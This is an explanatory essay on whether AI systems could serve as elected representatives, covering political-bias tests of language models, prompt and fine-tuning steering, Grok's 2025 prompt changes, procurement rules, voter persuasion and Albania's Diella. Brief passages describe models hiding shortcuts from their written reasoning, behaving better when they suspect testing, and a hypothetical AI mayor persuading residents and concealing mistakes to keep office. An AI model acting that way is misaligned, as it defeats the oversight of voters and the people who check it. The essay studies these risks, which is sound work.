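In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) gave models a test closer to a legislator's work by having them vote on more than 15,000 real motions and initiatives from the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliaments. They removed the preambles, which often contain persuasive language, and compared the models' votes with those of the parties. The models voted most like parties of the centre and left, and least like conservative and far-right ones. In the Netherlands, they voted like the centre-left on economics but were closer to moderate and mildly traditional parties on cultural questions. Most of the models were small and already old when the study appeared, so its method is now more useful than its findings.

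*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) used both kinds of test on 66 models. On a Swiss questionnaire that matches voters with candidates, the models resembled the Social Democrats and Greens, but on questions from real Swiss referendums they agreed most with two centrist and centre-right parties. The study suggests that models may endorse progressive principles in the abstract but be less willing to support concrete proposals that come with drawbacks and counterarguments. If so, questionnaires exaggerate how far left a model in office would govern, since a council mostly votes on concrete proposals.

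Two of the 66 models voted no in the referendums regardless of the proposal's political direction. They would look balanced on a left–right scale because they reject left-wing and right-wing proposals about equally. In office, they would block nearly everything, which favors people who prefer the status quo.

### Ratings by users and by other models

Open answers are closer to how people use chatbots, but somebody has to judge them. In 2025, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall had 10,007 Americans compare anonymous answers from 24 models on 30 political topics, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models were biased towards Democratic views. They saw Google's models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. Schaul found the same two extremes a year later, using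 many of the same questions.

Agreement between the parties is good evidence of a slant, because Democrats had no obvious reason to complain about one in their favour. The perceived slant varied by subject. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. A simple instruction to be neutral reduced the perceived slant. But the raters judged how an answer sounded, and an answer full of phrases like "careful consideration" can sound neutral while leaving out the best argument for one side.

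Developers mostly use other language models to judge answers for bias, which lets them test thousands of answers. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics, with each topic in five versions from angrily liberal to angrily conservative. GPT-5 graded the answers for dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, expressing political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing to answer without good reason. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased, the older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107. OpenAI reports that the GPT-5 models reduced bias by about 30%, and that angry liberal questions biased answers more than angry conservative ones.

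OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in real use showed any sign of political bias. The total includes answers on nonpolitical topics, such as recipes and spreadsheet formulas. If, hypothetically, 1% of answers were about politics, the estimate would still allow bias in up to 1% of those political answers.

Anthropic tests for political bias by giving a model paired prompts that request the same task from opposite sides, for example a case for the Democrats' healthcare policy and one for the Republicans', and checking whether both get equal effort. A model that writes three careful paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other scores badly. In Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), which used 1,350 pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4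 66%.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the grading even though Claude was among the models tested, but GPT-5 agreed with it on 92% of the cases that both graded. They disagreed most over Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply was pleasant and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. The percentages make the comparison between companies look more precise than it is, because Anthropic tested Claude, Grok and Llama with their system prompts and the other two models without one.

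Paired prompts can detect a model that works harder for one side, which a questionnaire would miss. But a model that helps both sides equally well may still favor one when it has to choose, and paired prompts can't detect that preference. Grok 4's 96% is therefore compatible with the conservative positions that Bruinsma and colleagues found in a later version of Grok.

### Fair in conversation, useless on a tied vote

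OpenAI and Anthropic are both trying to build chatbots that don't reveal political views. OpenAI counts it as a fault when a model expresses a political opinion of its own. Anthropic has trained Claude to answer so that "someone could neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". These are sensible aims for products that people of every party use. Hall told Schaul that Americans preferred neutral answers even to answers that matched their own party's views.

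Staying out of controversies is different for a representative, because abstaining is also a political choice. Suppose a council of nine splits four to four over closing a library, and the ninth member is a model that has learned to avoid controversy. It presents both cases well and abstains. If tied motions fail, the library stays open, just as it would have if the model had voted against closure. Abstaining protects whatever already exists, and no one has to defend that choice.

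The operator could forbid abstentions, but voters would then have little idea how the model would vote, because its developer had spent years training it not to show a preference and testing whether it did. Most people would be wary of a human candidate who answered every campaign question with a balanced overview. On this argument, training a model to decline political opinions makes it a good chatbot but also makes it unfit for office.

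The argument works well against a candidate like VIC, whose politics even Miller could only guess at. It is weaker against a model with a declared platform, because models are reticent only by default. When Bruinsma and colleagues instructed models to support proposals, 83% to 93% of the resulting texts did so, and when they instructed them to oppose proposals, 97% to 99% did. Anthropic says that businesses building on Claude don't have to follow Anthropic's standards of even-handedness and can configure Claude to reflect their own values. So a party could instruct a model to support its manifesto, and the model would probably do so on every issue the manifesto covers. On issues it doesn't cover, such as the dog breeders, the model would still fall back on its defaults.

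Even-handedness is still the right standard for part of the work. A twin that interviews its owner shouldn't steer her answers, and a model that summarises a public consultation should treat both sides alike. But bias has to mean something else when the model votes. A conservative's twin that splits its votes evenly between left and right is badly biased, because it should be as conservative as she is. An AI office-holder should be compared with the platform it stood on. A tester could take bills the platform doesn't mention, ask the office-holder's voters what they would want, and check whether the model's errors all favour one side. Neither OpenAI's evaluation nor Anthropic's does anything like this, since neither company was testing a candidate.

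Voters could also look at the model's voting record. Chen and colleagues' method would work for a single town. Before the election, the operator would run the model, with its full instructions, on the last few hundred motions the council considered and publish every vote. Residents could then see how it votes on motions its platform doesn't cover. Most new human candidates can't offer such a record. The record would describe the model in office only while the model and its instructions stayed the same.

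## Who can change a model's politics

After voters choose a language model, others can still change it without asking the voters. The developer can retrain it. The operator, who runs it from day to day, can rewrite its system prompt or fine-tune it. A government can pressure the developer through laws and contracts, and anyone with a website can change what the model finds when it searches the web.

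### How far a prompt can move a model

Steerability is how far instructions or further training can change a model's political behaviour. Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, measured it in seven models from different companies, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3. They wrote system prompts of 70 to 250 words describing twelve political characters, who were economically left-wing, economically right-wing, authoritarian or libertarian, ranging from moderate to extreme. Each model answered 70 questions like those on the Political Compass, ten times as each character and ten times without one.

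The choice of role explained about 88% of the variation in answers on economics and 93% on social questions, while the choice of model explained less than 3%. The figures for role are high partly because the researchers wrote characters whose politics were far apart. The low figure for the models is more informative, because it would have been higher if a model had refused to play some of the roles. On a scale from 0 (complete authority) to 100 (complete liberty), the models averaged about 56 without a role and about 6 when playing hardline authoritarians.

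The prompts also made the models choose the neutral answer less often. Without a role, they chose it 38% of the time, but as radical economic leftists they chose it only 2% of the time. An operator can therefore use one paragraph to make a chatbot abstain less and to decide which way it votes, so a voter who knows only which company made the model knows very little about its politics.

A prompt can strongly shift a model's politics without controlling them precisely. Five of the seven models gave less left-wing answers on economics when playing a radical leftist than when playing the next milder version of the role. The models also rarely combined left-wing economics with traditional values, or free markets with progressive ones, and in smaller trials this remained true even when the prompt asked for such a combination. Many people hold such mixed views. A pensioner who wants the railways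 nationalised and thinks society has become too permissive could write an accurate prompt and still get a representative that drifts towards the standard left.

Researchers have disagreed about whether models move more easily in one political direction. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025), right-wing authoritarian descriptions moved every model as intended, while left-wing libertarian ones had mixed effects. Bućan and colleagues think the models' starting point explains much of this difference, because most models start on the progressive left and have further to move to reach the right. The most extreme right-wing economic prompt moved models 52 points on average, compared with 38 for its left-wing counterpart, but models ended up slightly closer to the target with the left-wing prompt.

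An operator can also shift a model's politics by accident. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* found that the jobs and interests in a character's description were associated with changes in the models' politics, presumably because the models had learned which opinions usually go with those jobs and interests. A town that asks its model to speak like a friendly local farmer may also get some of the opinions the model associates with farmers.

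Better models will probably be easier to steer. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, the larger versions of two model families followed political roles more closely than the smaller versions. All these tests made models pick from fixed answers, which may exaggerate the effect, but the models asked to write Swedish speeches and letters followed instructions almost as closely.

### Grok's prompt in 2025

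The best-documented changes to a chatbot's politics concern Grok, which Elon Musk's company xAI develops and operates. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that in February 2025 a new line in the system prompt briefly stopped Grok from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation, which xAI blamed on an employee. In May, an employee acting alone added a passage about "white genocide" in South Africa, and Grok repeated the idea in public until xAI disabled it.

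Later changes followed complaints from Musk. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes how one answer changed. When asked in mid-May whether the left or the right had been more violent in America since 2016, Grok didn't pick either. In June it answered a user that right-wing violence "tends to be more deadly", and Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. By 6 July the prompt included an instruction to be politically incorrect, and with that prompt Grok answered that the left was associated with more violent incidents.

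Within days, Grok was praising Hitler. xAI apologised and withdrew the instruction, but on 15 July it restored an earlier prompt that again allowed politically incorrect answers.

The New York Times measured the overall effect by using xAI's old prompts to ask Grok 41 political questions from a survey organisation. By 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy, but about a third had moved to the left, mostly on subjects such as abortion and discrimination, according to the Times passage in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). The version that xAI sold to businesses without these prompts was much more neutral, so most of the slant came from the prompts. xAI could change Grok's politics overnight by editing them, but it couldn't make every answer move the way Musk wanted.

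Fortune (2025) reported on 8 July that users were already complaining about a rightward tilt, after Grok wrote that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental". But Grok answers in public on a huge social network, where thousands of people compare its replies. Far fewer people would watch an AI mayor in a town of 60,000, and its operator would have strong reason to avoid anything as obvious as praise for Hitler.

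Outsiders can detect subtler changes with a statistical test adapted in *Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025). They ask a chatbot the same questions several times on two occasions and convert each answer into numbers that represent its meaning. They then repeatedly shuffle the two sets of answers together to see whether the real difference between them is larger than chance would produce. In trials with three models, some of which had instructions to let a conspiracy theory influence their answers without mentioning it, the test was right 95% to 100% of the time. It also made no mistakes in 50 comparisons involving a real Grok 4 prompt.

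The test shows that something changed, but someone has to read the answers to find out whether the change was political. The test also requires answers from before the change, so it could not detect an instruction that the operator had hidden in the prompt since the first day.

### Changes that leave the prompt alone

Fine-tuning is harder to see. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on sets of 50 to 200 questions and answers about a single subject. One set answered economics questions in dry academic prose that favoured free markets. The model trained on it moved to the right on criminal justice, the environment, and even everyday matters such as holidays and food. Training on left-leaning answers to the same questions moved GPT-4.1 to the left.

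Graham and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained one model on 100 chatty answers about songs, written in the voice of a conservative working-class American who loves country music. When they then asked it open questions, such as what it thought of a particular group of people, 51% of its answers contained extreme views, compared with none of the original model's. Putting a few of the training examples in the original model's prompt usually shifted its answers in the same direction, but much less.

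People can change a model's politics without meaning to. Even the economics answers that Graham and colleagues wrote to be balanced moved the model somewhat to the right. A city that fine-tuned its AI mayor on a year of sensible procurement advice could also change the mayor's answers about policing. In the study, the model's score on a standard maths test barely changed, so a routine check of its abilities wouldn't reveal the political shift. Voters could find it only by testing the model on subjects unrelated to the training.

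Developers have more control than operators, because they decide what the model is like before anyone writes a prompt. Bućan and colleagues point out that an operator can move a model's default position, but only retraining can make the model take a position that no prompt can produce. Developers normally make such changes in a new version, after weeks or months of work. Some developers publish rules for how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, which also sets out whose instructions take priority. Voters can read these rules, but they can't tell from them whether the training worked.

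A model can go wrong without being instructed to, as Grok 4 did in July 2025 when it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. According to xAI, as quoted in Willison (2025), a question like "What do you think?" led the model to reason that an AI has no opinions, and then to search for what xAI or Musk had said so that it could align itself with the company. The prompt had not caused the problem, but xAI responded by adding a line to it and publishing the change. The line told Grok to base its answers on "independent analysis", according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025).

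### Governments as customers and censors

A government can influence models' politics by choosing which ones to buy. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an order called Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government. It requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and neutral, and not to favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A model with a published party platform might therefore qualify.

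The order's definition of neutrality is odd because its example of a dogma comes from the left. The Office of Management and Budget dropped the example when it turned the order into purchasing rules that December, in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Under these rules, agencies must ask sellers for basic documents about the model and a way to report violations. They may also ask for system prompts, the results of bias tests, and any changes the developer made to satisfy another government. An agency can end the contract if a seller refuses to correct a violation. The rules expire in December 2027 unless the office renews them.

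Enforcement looks weak so far. Hickok (2026) objects in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* that sellers assess their own models and that agencies need to amend existing contracts only "to the extent practicable". Hickok's organisation was among those that told the government Grok was neither objective nor neutral, but federal agencies kept using it. The public can't see most of what sellers disclose, and complaints about a biased answer usually go to the seller.

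Later steps gave the order more force. An early draft of a contract clause from the General Services Administration, which buys for many agencies, would have let the government test a model for bias at any time without revealing how, and suspend a model that failed (Subject to Inquiry, 2026, *GSA AI procurement rules would introduce new disclosure and use rights requirements*). The revised draft still required developers to follow the neutrality principles (Crowell & Moring, 2026, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*). On 20 October 2026 the Pentagon sent its buyers standard contract language and reminded them that compliance was mandatory (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

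It is unclear whether the order has changed any model's answers. The Pentagon's templates came fifteen months after the president signed it, while xAI rewrote Grok's prompt several times in one month. But a government can influence many models at once. Other users won't be affected if a developer keeps a separate version for federal agencies. But if it adjusts the one model it sells to everybody, a town's AI mayor could change its votes because of a federal contract the town isn't party to.

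Other governments influence models without talking to the developers. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that commercial models gave more positive answers about China's leaders and institutions when asked in Chinese than in English. Across countries, answers in the local language were more favourable to the government where the press was less free. They trace this to state-controlled media in the training data, though the comparison between countries shows only a correlation. The tests date from 2023 and 2024. Messing, one of the researchers, later found that newer models could complete phrases from state media more often than older ones.

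This kind of influence builds up over years, and voters would have little chance of noticing it because they couldn't compare the model's politics before and after. In a town whose residents speak different languages, the AI mayor might also be more respectful of a foreign government in one language than in another.

### Anyone with a website

Most chatbots now search the internet before they answer questions about current events, so outsiders can change an answer without changing the model itself. Dustin Lloyd, a Democrat running in a 2026 primary for Missouri's state legislature, found that chatbots had little information about him. When he asked one whom voters should support, it recommended his opponent, Tanya Lakins, and cited her focus on small businesses. After Lloyd added a page of questions and answers about himself to his website, the chatbot recommended him instead (The Straits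 Times, 2026, *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them*).

Lloyd's success proves little, because chatbots vary their answers anyway and ChatGPT seldom recommended a candidate when American voters asked it before the midterms. But the research company Caucus AI found that new text on Wikipedia appeared in a chatbot's answers after only about 12 minutes.

Candidates sometimes have good reason to intervene. A man running for the board of a Denver transport authority discovered that chatbots treated the office as if it didn't exist. He got profiles on the election website Ballotpedia for himself and his opponents so that the race would appear there, according to Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026). Some people would have more to gain from influencing an AI mayor that searched the web before a vote. A developer who wanted planning permission could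 publish a dozen pages about the benefits of the scheme, and residents who checked the model's prompt would find nothing wrong.

Models also use text written by other models. By March 2026, AI systems had cited Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's model Grok, about 356,000 times. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) compares its account of an Ohio abortion law with Wikipedia's. Wikipedia says only that the governor signed the law, while Grokipedia also describes him as "a longstanding pro-life advocate". That phrase may be accurate, but a program that classifies political text put the probability that the sentence came from a supporter of conservatives at close to 100%. A town that chose a different model as its mayor could still get some of Grok's framing through the articles that model reads.

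When models draft a consensus from citizens' comments, people can also manipulate the models through those comments. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* found that hostile text can shift the outcome of such a deliberation, and that it has less effect on models that reason before they answer.

### When the representative changes the voters

Models can also influence voters. Before the 2024 presidential election, researchers asked 2,306 Americans how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, then had each of them talk to a chatbot that argued for one of the two. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that the chatbots slightly strengthened the views of people who already favored the candidate being promoted, and had a larger effect on people who didn't. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Marketplace that the effects were perhaps three to four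 times those of a standard political advertisement.

The effects were larger in Canada's 2025 election. One in 11 people who talked to a chatbot supporting Mark Carney switched to him, and one in 13 switched to Pierre Poilievre after talking to a chatbot supporting him (Lin, *Governing AI Persuasion*). The conversations lasted six to ten minutes. These were stated intentions, and the participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them, so the effect on real votes could differ. In the American experiment, about 30% of the immediate effect lasted more than a month.

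Later work suggests that the effect extends beyond what people tell researchers. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizable effects on political behaviour. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than skilled human persuaders, including four world debating champions. Few mayors could be as persuasive, and an AI could also talk to every resident of a city in the same evening, which no mayor could do.

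Persuasion is part of a representative's job. Burke tried to persuade Bristol when he explained why he wouldn't take instructions, and good arguments ought to change some minds. In the 2025 experiments, facts and evidence worked better than talk about the candidates' personalities. But the chatbots sometimes got the facts wrong, and in all three countries this happened more often when they argued for right-wing candidates. A related study found that the chatbots that gave the most information were the most persuasive and gave the most misinformation, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*.

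The larger problem is that the model might also measure public opinion. Suppose 46% of a town supports an AI mayor's plan for a bus line and 54% opposes it. The mayor discusses the plan with everybody, and one in eleven opponents changes their mind. Support rises to 50.9%, the mayor reports a majority, and the town signs the contract. If only 30% of the change lasts, support falls to 47.5% about a month later.

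These numbers overstate the mayor's influence, because they come from conversations about candidates and don't account for replies from opponents. But the example shows how a representative could produce the approval it later cites as its reason for acting. Whoever controls the prompt would then control both the representative's vote and some of the evidence that voters wanted it.

### What the remedies cover

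People who worry about hidden control usually propose open weights, a published prompt, a frozen version or public ownership. Open weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, released so that anyone can download and run it. A frozen version would stay the same for a whole term of office.

| Remedy | Developer or government changes the model | Operator changes the prompt | Operator fine-tunes the model | Outsiders change what it reads | Model persuades voters |
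|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Covered if the town keeps its own copy | Not covered | Covered only if the operator releases the new weights | Not covered | Not covered |
| Published prompt | Not covered | Covered if someone checks that it is the one in use | Not covered | Not covered | Partly covered |
| Frozen version | Covered | Covered if the prompt is frozen too | Covered | Not covered if it searches the web | Not covered |
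| Public ownership | Partly covered | Moves control to officials | Moves control to officials | Not covered | Not covered |

With open weights, a town that has a model as its mayor can keep running it after the developer has replaced it, and no company can shut it off as OpenAI did with VIC. Outsiders can also check whether the operator is using the model it names. The test in *API-TAIL* (2026) sends 200 requests, for less than 16 cents, and measures how unlikely the replies would be if they came from the named model. When a provider secretly answered 10% of requests with a different model, the test caught it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. But *API-TAIL* treats a different default system prompt as legitimate, so its test is not designed to detect the kind of change that xAI made to Grok.

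Published weights are much less useful without the prompt, because residents don't know how the mayor uses them. If a town published both, residents could run their own copy of the mayor and see whether its answers matched, provided the published prompt was the real one. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes another way to compare a running model with a reference copy, and tries it on models with a hidden prompt. Publishing only the prompt would also be much less useful, because residents couldn't check it without the weights.

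Publishing a chatbot's instructions also makes it less persuasive. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Support rose by 12.6 points out of 100 among people who received no warning, and by 13.1 among those who saw a label identifying it as AI. Almost everyone knew they were talking to an AI anyway. Among people who saw both the label and the chatbot's instructions, including the one to hide its purpose, support rose by only 6.3 points.

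That is a large reduction for a short notice, but half of the effect remained. Participants saw the instructions on a card just before the conversation, but few residents would look for a file on the town's website. The notice might also become less effective once people had seen it fifty times.

Freezing the model and its prompt for a term would keep the record of its votes on old motions accurate, but it would also preserve any faults. If a town had elected Grok with its prompt of early July 2025, when it was praising Hitler, a strict freeze would have kept that version in office for four years. A more workable rule would allow changes only after the operator had published them, run the new version on the same old motions and shown which votes changed. The model would still need current information, so outsiders could influence it through the web. The operator could limit this by restricting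 it to documents on the public record, though somebody would have to decide what goes into the record.

Under public ownership, councillors could rewrite the instructions of the AI mayor that is supposed to keep them in check. It would be safer to give control to an independent board whose members serve fixed terms, like the boards that run some public broadcasters. But few towns could afford to train their own model. Most would probably own the computer and the prompt but download the model from a company, and the model would keep any political leanings it got from the company's training.

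Even if a town adopted all four measures, its AI mayor could still talk residents into agreeing with it. The best protection against that is to have an independent pollster measure residents' opinions. The pollster could ask a random sample about the bus line before the mayor discusses it with anyone, and ask again a few months afterwards. The pollster should also keep some residents out of the mayor's conversations as a comparison group. If support rises only among those who talked to the mayor, and most of the rise then disappears, the council should hesitate to treat that support as consent.

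## Holding an AI representative to account, and what the law allows

Suppose an AI mayor cuts the money for clearing storm drains, and the next spring 200 homes flood. A pollster can measure how angry the residents are, but the residents will also want somebody to answer for the flooding. To hold a representative to account, they have to find out who made the decision, get the true reasons for it, punish whoever was responsible, and be able to remove them. Human mayors often avoid being held to account because one of these steps fails. An AI mayor would be easier to investigate than a human in some ways, but much harder to punish.

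### Tracing one decision

The model produced the cut, but any of several things could have caused it. The operator's prompt may have told the model to avoid tax rises. The developer's latest update may have led it to give less weight to rare disasters, or the public works department may have left the flood risk out of its papers. The cause could also have been chance, because models usually choose their words partly at random, and a second run might have kept the money.

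Investigators could separate these causes if the operator had kept the exact version of the model, its prompt and the documents it received. They could rerun the decision twenty times with the line about taxes and twenty times without it. If the model cut the budget in 18 runs with the line and in three without it, the line caused most of the cuts, and whoever wrote it should have to explain it. Investigators can't run this test on a human mayor. But if the operator discarded the records, the developer, the operator and the department can each blame the others, and no one can prove them wrong.

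Residents will also ask the AI mayor for its reasons, but a fluent answer by itself is weak evidence of how it reached a decision. In the Zurich budget experiment, models produced convincing explanations for their votes even though the numbering of the projects had affected the result. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which seems like better evidence because it comes before the decision.

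Developers can accidentally make a model's written reasoning less useful as evidence. If they penalise the model in training whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut, such as guessing a figure it should have looked up, it may learn to keep guessing without mentioning it.

An operator could easily make the same mistake for political reasons. Suppose residents read the reasoning behind the drains vote and are furious to find the sentence "turnout in the affected streets is low", so the operator trains the model not to write such things. The model may stop considering turnout, or it may only stop mentioning it. Investigators could check which by changing the turnout figures in the documents and running the vote again, which is better evidence than anything the model writes about itself. The operator would do better to leave the reasoning alone and publish it, including the embarrassing parts,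 but few operators facing an election would want to.

A model may also behave better during vetting before an election than it would in office if it suspects that it is being tested, and some models do voice this suspicion.

Penalizing an AI representative is the hardest part of holding it to account. A town can fine the operator or cancel its contract, but it can do little to the model that the model would have reason to avoid. Removal looks easier, since a chatbot does not resist leaving office, but the same model can return at the next election with a new name and voice. If the problem was in the prompt, replacing the model while keeping the person who wrote its instructions changes very little. People other than the voters can also remove the representative, as VIC's operator discovered when OpenAI closed his account.

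### Elections that punish and elections that select

How much it matters that a model can't be punished depends on what elections are for. The political scientist James Fearon (2012), in *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians*, says that one person is accountable to another if both understand that the first must act on the second's behalf, and the second can reward or punish the first for how they do it. Voters can use elections to punish, by voting out a mayor with a bad record so that the next one is afraid to govern badly. They can also use elections to select, by choosing the candidate who seems most likely to be honest and competent and to share their goals.

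These aims can conflict. Suppose a human mayor has neglected the drains, but her only opponent is plainly worse. Voters who want to punish her should vote her out, while voters thinking about the next four years should keep her. If she could predict that voters would keep her, the threat of defeat was never very strong. The popularity of term limits also fits selection better than punishment. Voters can't threaten a mayor with defeat in her last term, so anyone who relied only on that threat would oppose term limits.

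An AI mayor has no career to lose, so the threat of being voted out can hardly discipline it, but elections might still help voters select a good one. *Replacement and Reputation* (Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei, 2025) analyses a mathematical model in which some politicians always make an effort and others are opportunists who may shirk. Voters see how the person in office performs and decide whether to replace them. When incentives are weak, the opportunists are never fully disciplined, but good long-run results are still possible because voters can select politicians who always make an effort.

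A language model that never changed would suit this kind of election better than most people do, because its record would describe exactly the thing that voters were re-electing. Suppose half of the available models are good, meaning that they vote as residents would want on 90% of contested issues, and the other half manage only 60%. A town's model gets nine of its first ten votes right. A good model would do that with a probability of 0.387, and a bad one with a probability of 0.040, so the chance that the town has a good one is:

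0.387 / (0.387 + 0.040) = 91%

Now suppose the operator updates the model once a year, and each update has a 30% chance of producing an effectively different model, as likely to be bad as good. After four updates, the chance that the model in office is still the one that earned the record is only 24%. The chance that it is good has dropped to about 60%, not much better than the even odds the voters started with. These numbers are invented, but any update that can change how a model votes weakens the case for re-electing it on its record. Freezing the model would avoid this problem but would also preserve its faults.

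For elections to select better representatives, the candidates must also differ. In the analysis by Kartik and colleagues, voters who replace an opportunist have a chance of getting somebody better. If every candidate in a town were built on the same company's model, voters who removed one would get the same model with a different prompt.

Someone could try to restore the threat of punishment by building a model with the goal of staying in office. That goal would give it a reason to do its job, such as clearing the drains, but also to hide its mistakes and use its considerable persuasive power on the residents about to judge it. Politicians also have reasons to hide mistakes and sway voters, but they have less power to do so.

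### Diella

Albania has gone further than any other country in giving an AI system a place in government. In September 2025, Edi Rama presented the system, Diella, as the minister for public tenders. The legal documents were much more modest than his presentation, which seemed to hand power to something that nobody could vote out or put on trial.

On 12 September, President Bajram Begaj signed the decree that made Rama prime minister. Article 2 also made him responsible for establishing and running an AI ministry called Diella, according to Euronews Albania's *President Begaj Decrees 16 Ministers of the Rama 4 Government*. The later decree naming the ministers left Diella out, and the Albanian Government's official cabinet list mentions Diella only in Rama's entry. The 16 human ministers below him took an oath with a hand on the constitution.

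When journalists asked Begaj whether all this violated the constitution, he stopped short of calling Diella's role a ministerial post, CP24 (2025) reported. His office said that Article 2 gave the prime minister "a specific function", in a statement that appears in Euronews Albania's *How Will the Appointment of the ‘Virtual Minister’ Be Carried Out?*

Making Diella a minister in law would have been difficult. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) states that Article 100 of the constitution requires every member of the government to be a natural person. Article 100 does not contain those words, but other provisions have almost the same effect. Article 103 allows anyone who could be a member of parliament to become a minister, which presumably excludes software, and Article 99 requires ministers to swear an oath. Article 100 makes a government act valid only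 when the prime minister and the minister who proposed it have signed it.

On 18 September Rama showed parliament a video in which the avatar said, "I may not be human, but I am constitutional." Opposition members banged on their desks, and the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes. The opposition Democratic Party later challenged the arrangement in the Constitutional Court. The court rejected the party's request on 8 October 2026, according to Sheshi's report for the public broadcaster, *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën e PD për “Diellën”, lë në fuqi vendimin* (2026).

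The court's reasons became public in November. Thirty-nine of the party's members had challenged two provisions in the president's decrees. According to Koha Jonë's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e 39 deputetëve të PD për ministren virtuale* (2026), the court held that these provisions created no new ministry and were not normative, roughly meaning that they laid down no general rules. On that reasoning, the challenge failed because Diella was legally a chatbot to help Rama with a new task, which was much less than he had announced.

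Rama is formally accountable for Diella. Parliament can remove him, though a vote of no confidence succeeds only if more than half of all members elect a successor. Working out who decided a particular tender would be much harder. In October 2025 DW found no evidence that Diella had a real decision-making role, and the government had published nothing about Diella's training data, code or human supervisors. By August 2026, IntelliNews reported, the government had promised that Diella's decisions would be auditable but had not fully explained how it would oversee tenders. AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* points out that Diella differs from the AI candidates because it works on procurement, so it would probably help to choose which bids win. If a road-building firm lost a contract and suspected that Diella had marked its bid unfairly, the firm could hold Rama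 responsible but would have no explanation of the decision to examine.

So far, only officials and businessmen have faced consequences, and only over the tender-rigging case at AKSHI, the state agency that built Diella. By December 2025 the accusations against the agency's leaders included intimidation, according to Tirana Times' *A Structured Criminal Group Inside a National Security Institution* (2025). The agency's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy were put under house arrest. Prosecutors also suspect that an entrepreneur was kidnapped and threatened with death to make him drop appeals against more than a dozen of the agency's tenders. The authorities have ordered more than €40 million in property, vehicles and money to be seized. The investigation was still open on the anniversary of Diella's appointment, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la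 ministra creada con IA* (2026).

The prime minister answers for Diella and, as Tirana Times notes, also has authority over AKSHI, the agency that runs it. If an auditor ever examined Diella's decisions, it would matter a great deal whether the auditor also reported to him.

In a separate dispute, the actor Anila Bisha went to court in 2026, alleging that the government had used her face and voice without permission for the avatar of Diella, the AI minister. The government denies this. Diella has no legal existence and can't be a defendant, so Bisha had to take action against the government.

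Diella has meanwhile kept its public role, with the avatar presenting a new model of centralised procurement in a video message. 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* describes the model as a reform to increase transparency. The government's published plan leaves the decisions to officials, but Rama has said he is aiming to have AI carry out the entire procurement process, according to 24 Orë's *Rama*. If that happens, he will be formally responsible for thousands of decisions that neither he nor any official has looked at.

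### Who may stand for office

Rama could give Diella a title without making it a minister. Election rules are less flexible, because candidates typically must meet requirements of age, nationality, residence or electoral registration. A model can't meet these, so it is ineligible whether or not it could represent people. Wyoming's requirement of a "qualified elector" and Colombia's requirement that registrants be human both ruled out models in this way.

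Four American states have denied AI systems legal personhood, the capacity to have rights and duties in law. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*. Tennessee has since done the same, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026). The lawmakers who wrote the early laws were mostly thinking about animals and the environment. Idaho's law also covers inanimate objects, and a Washington state bill that borrows its definitions from Utah's law lists AI with atmospheric gases and the weather.

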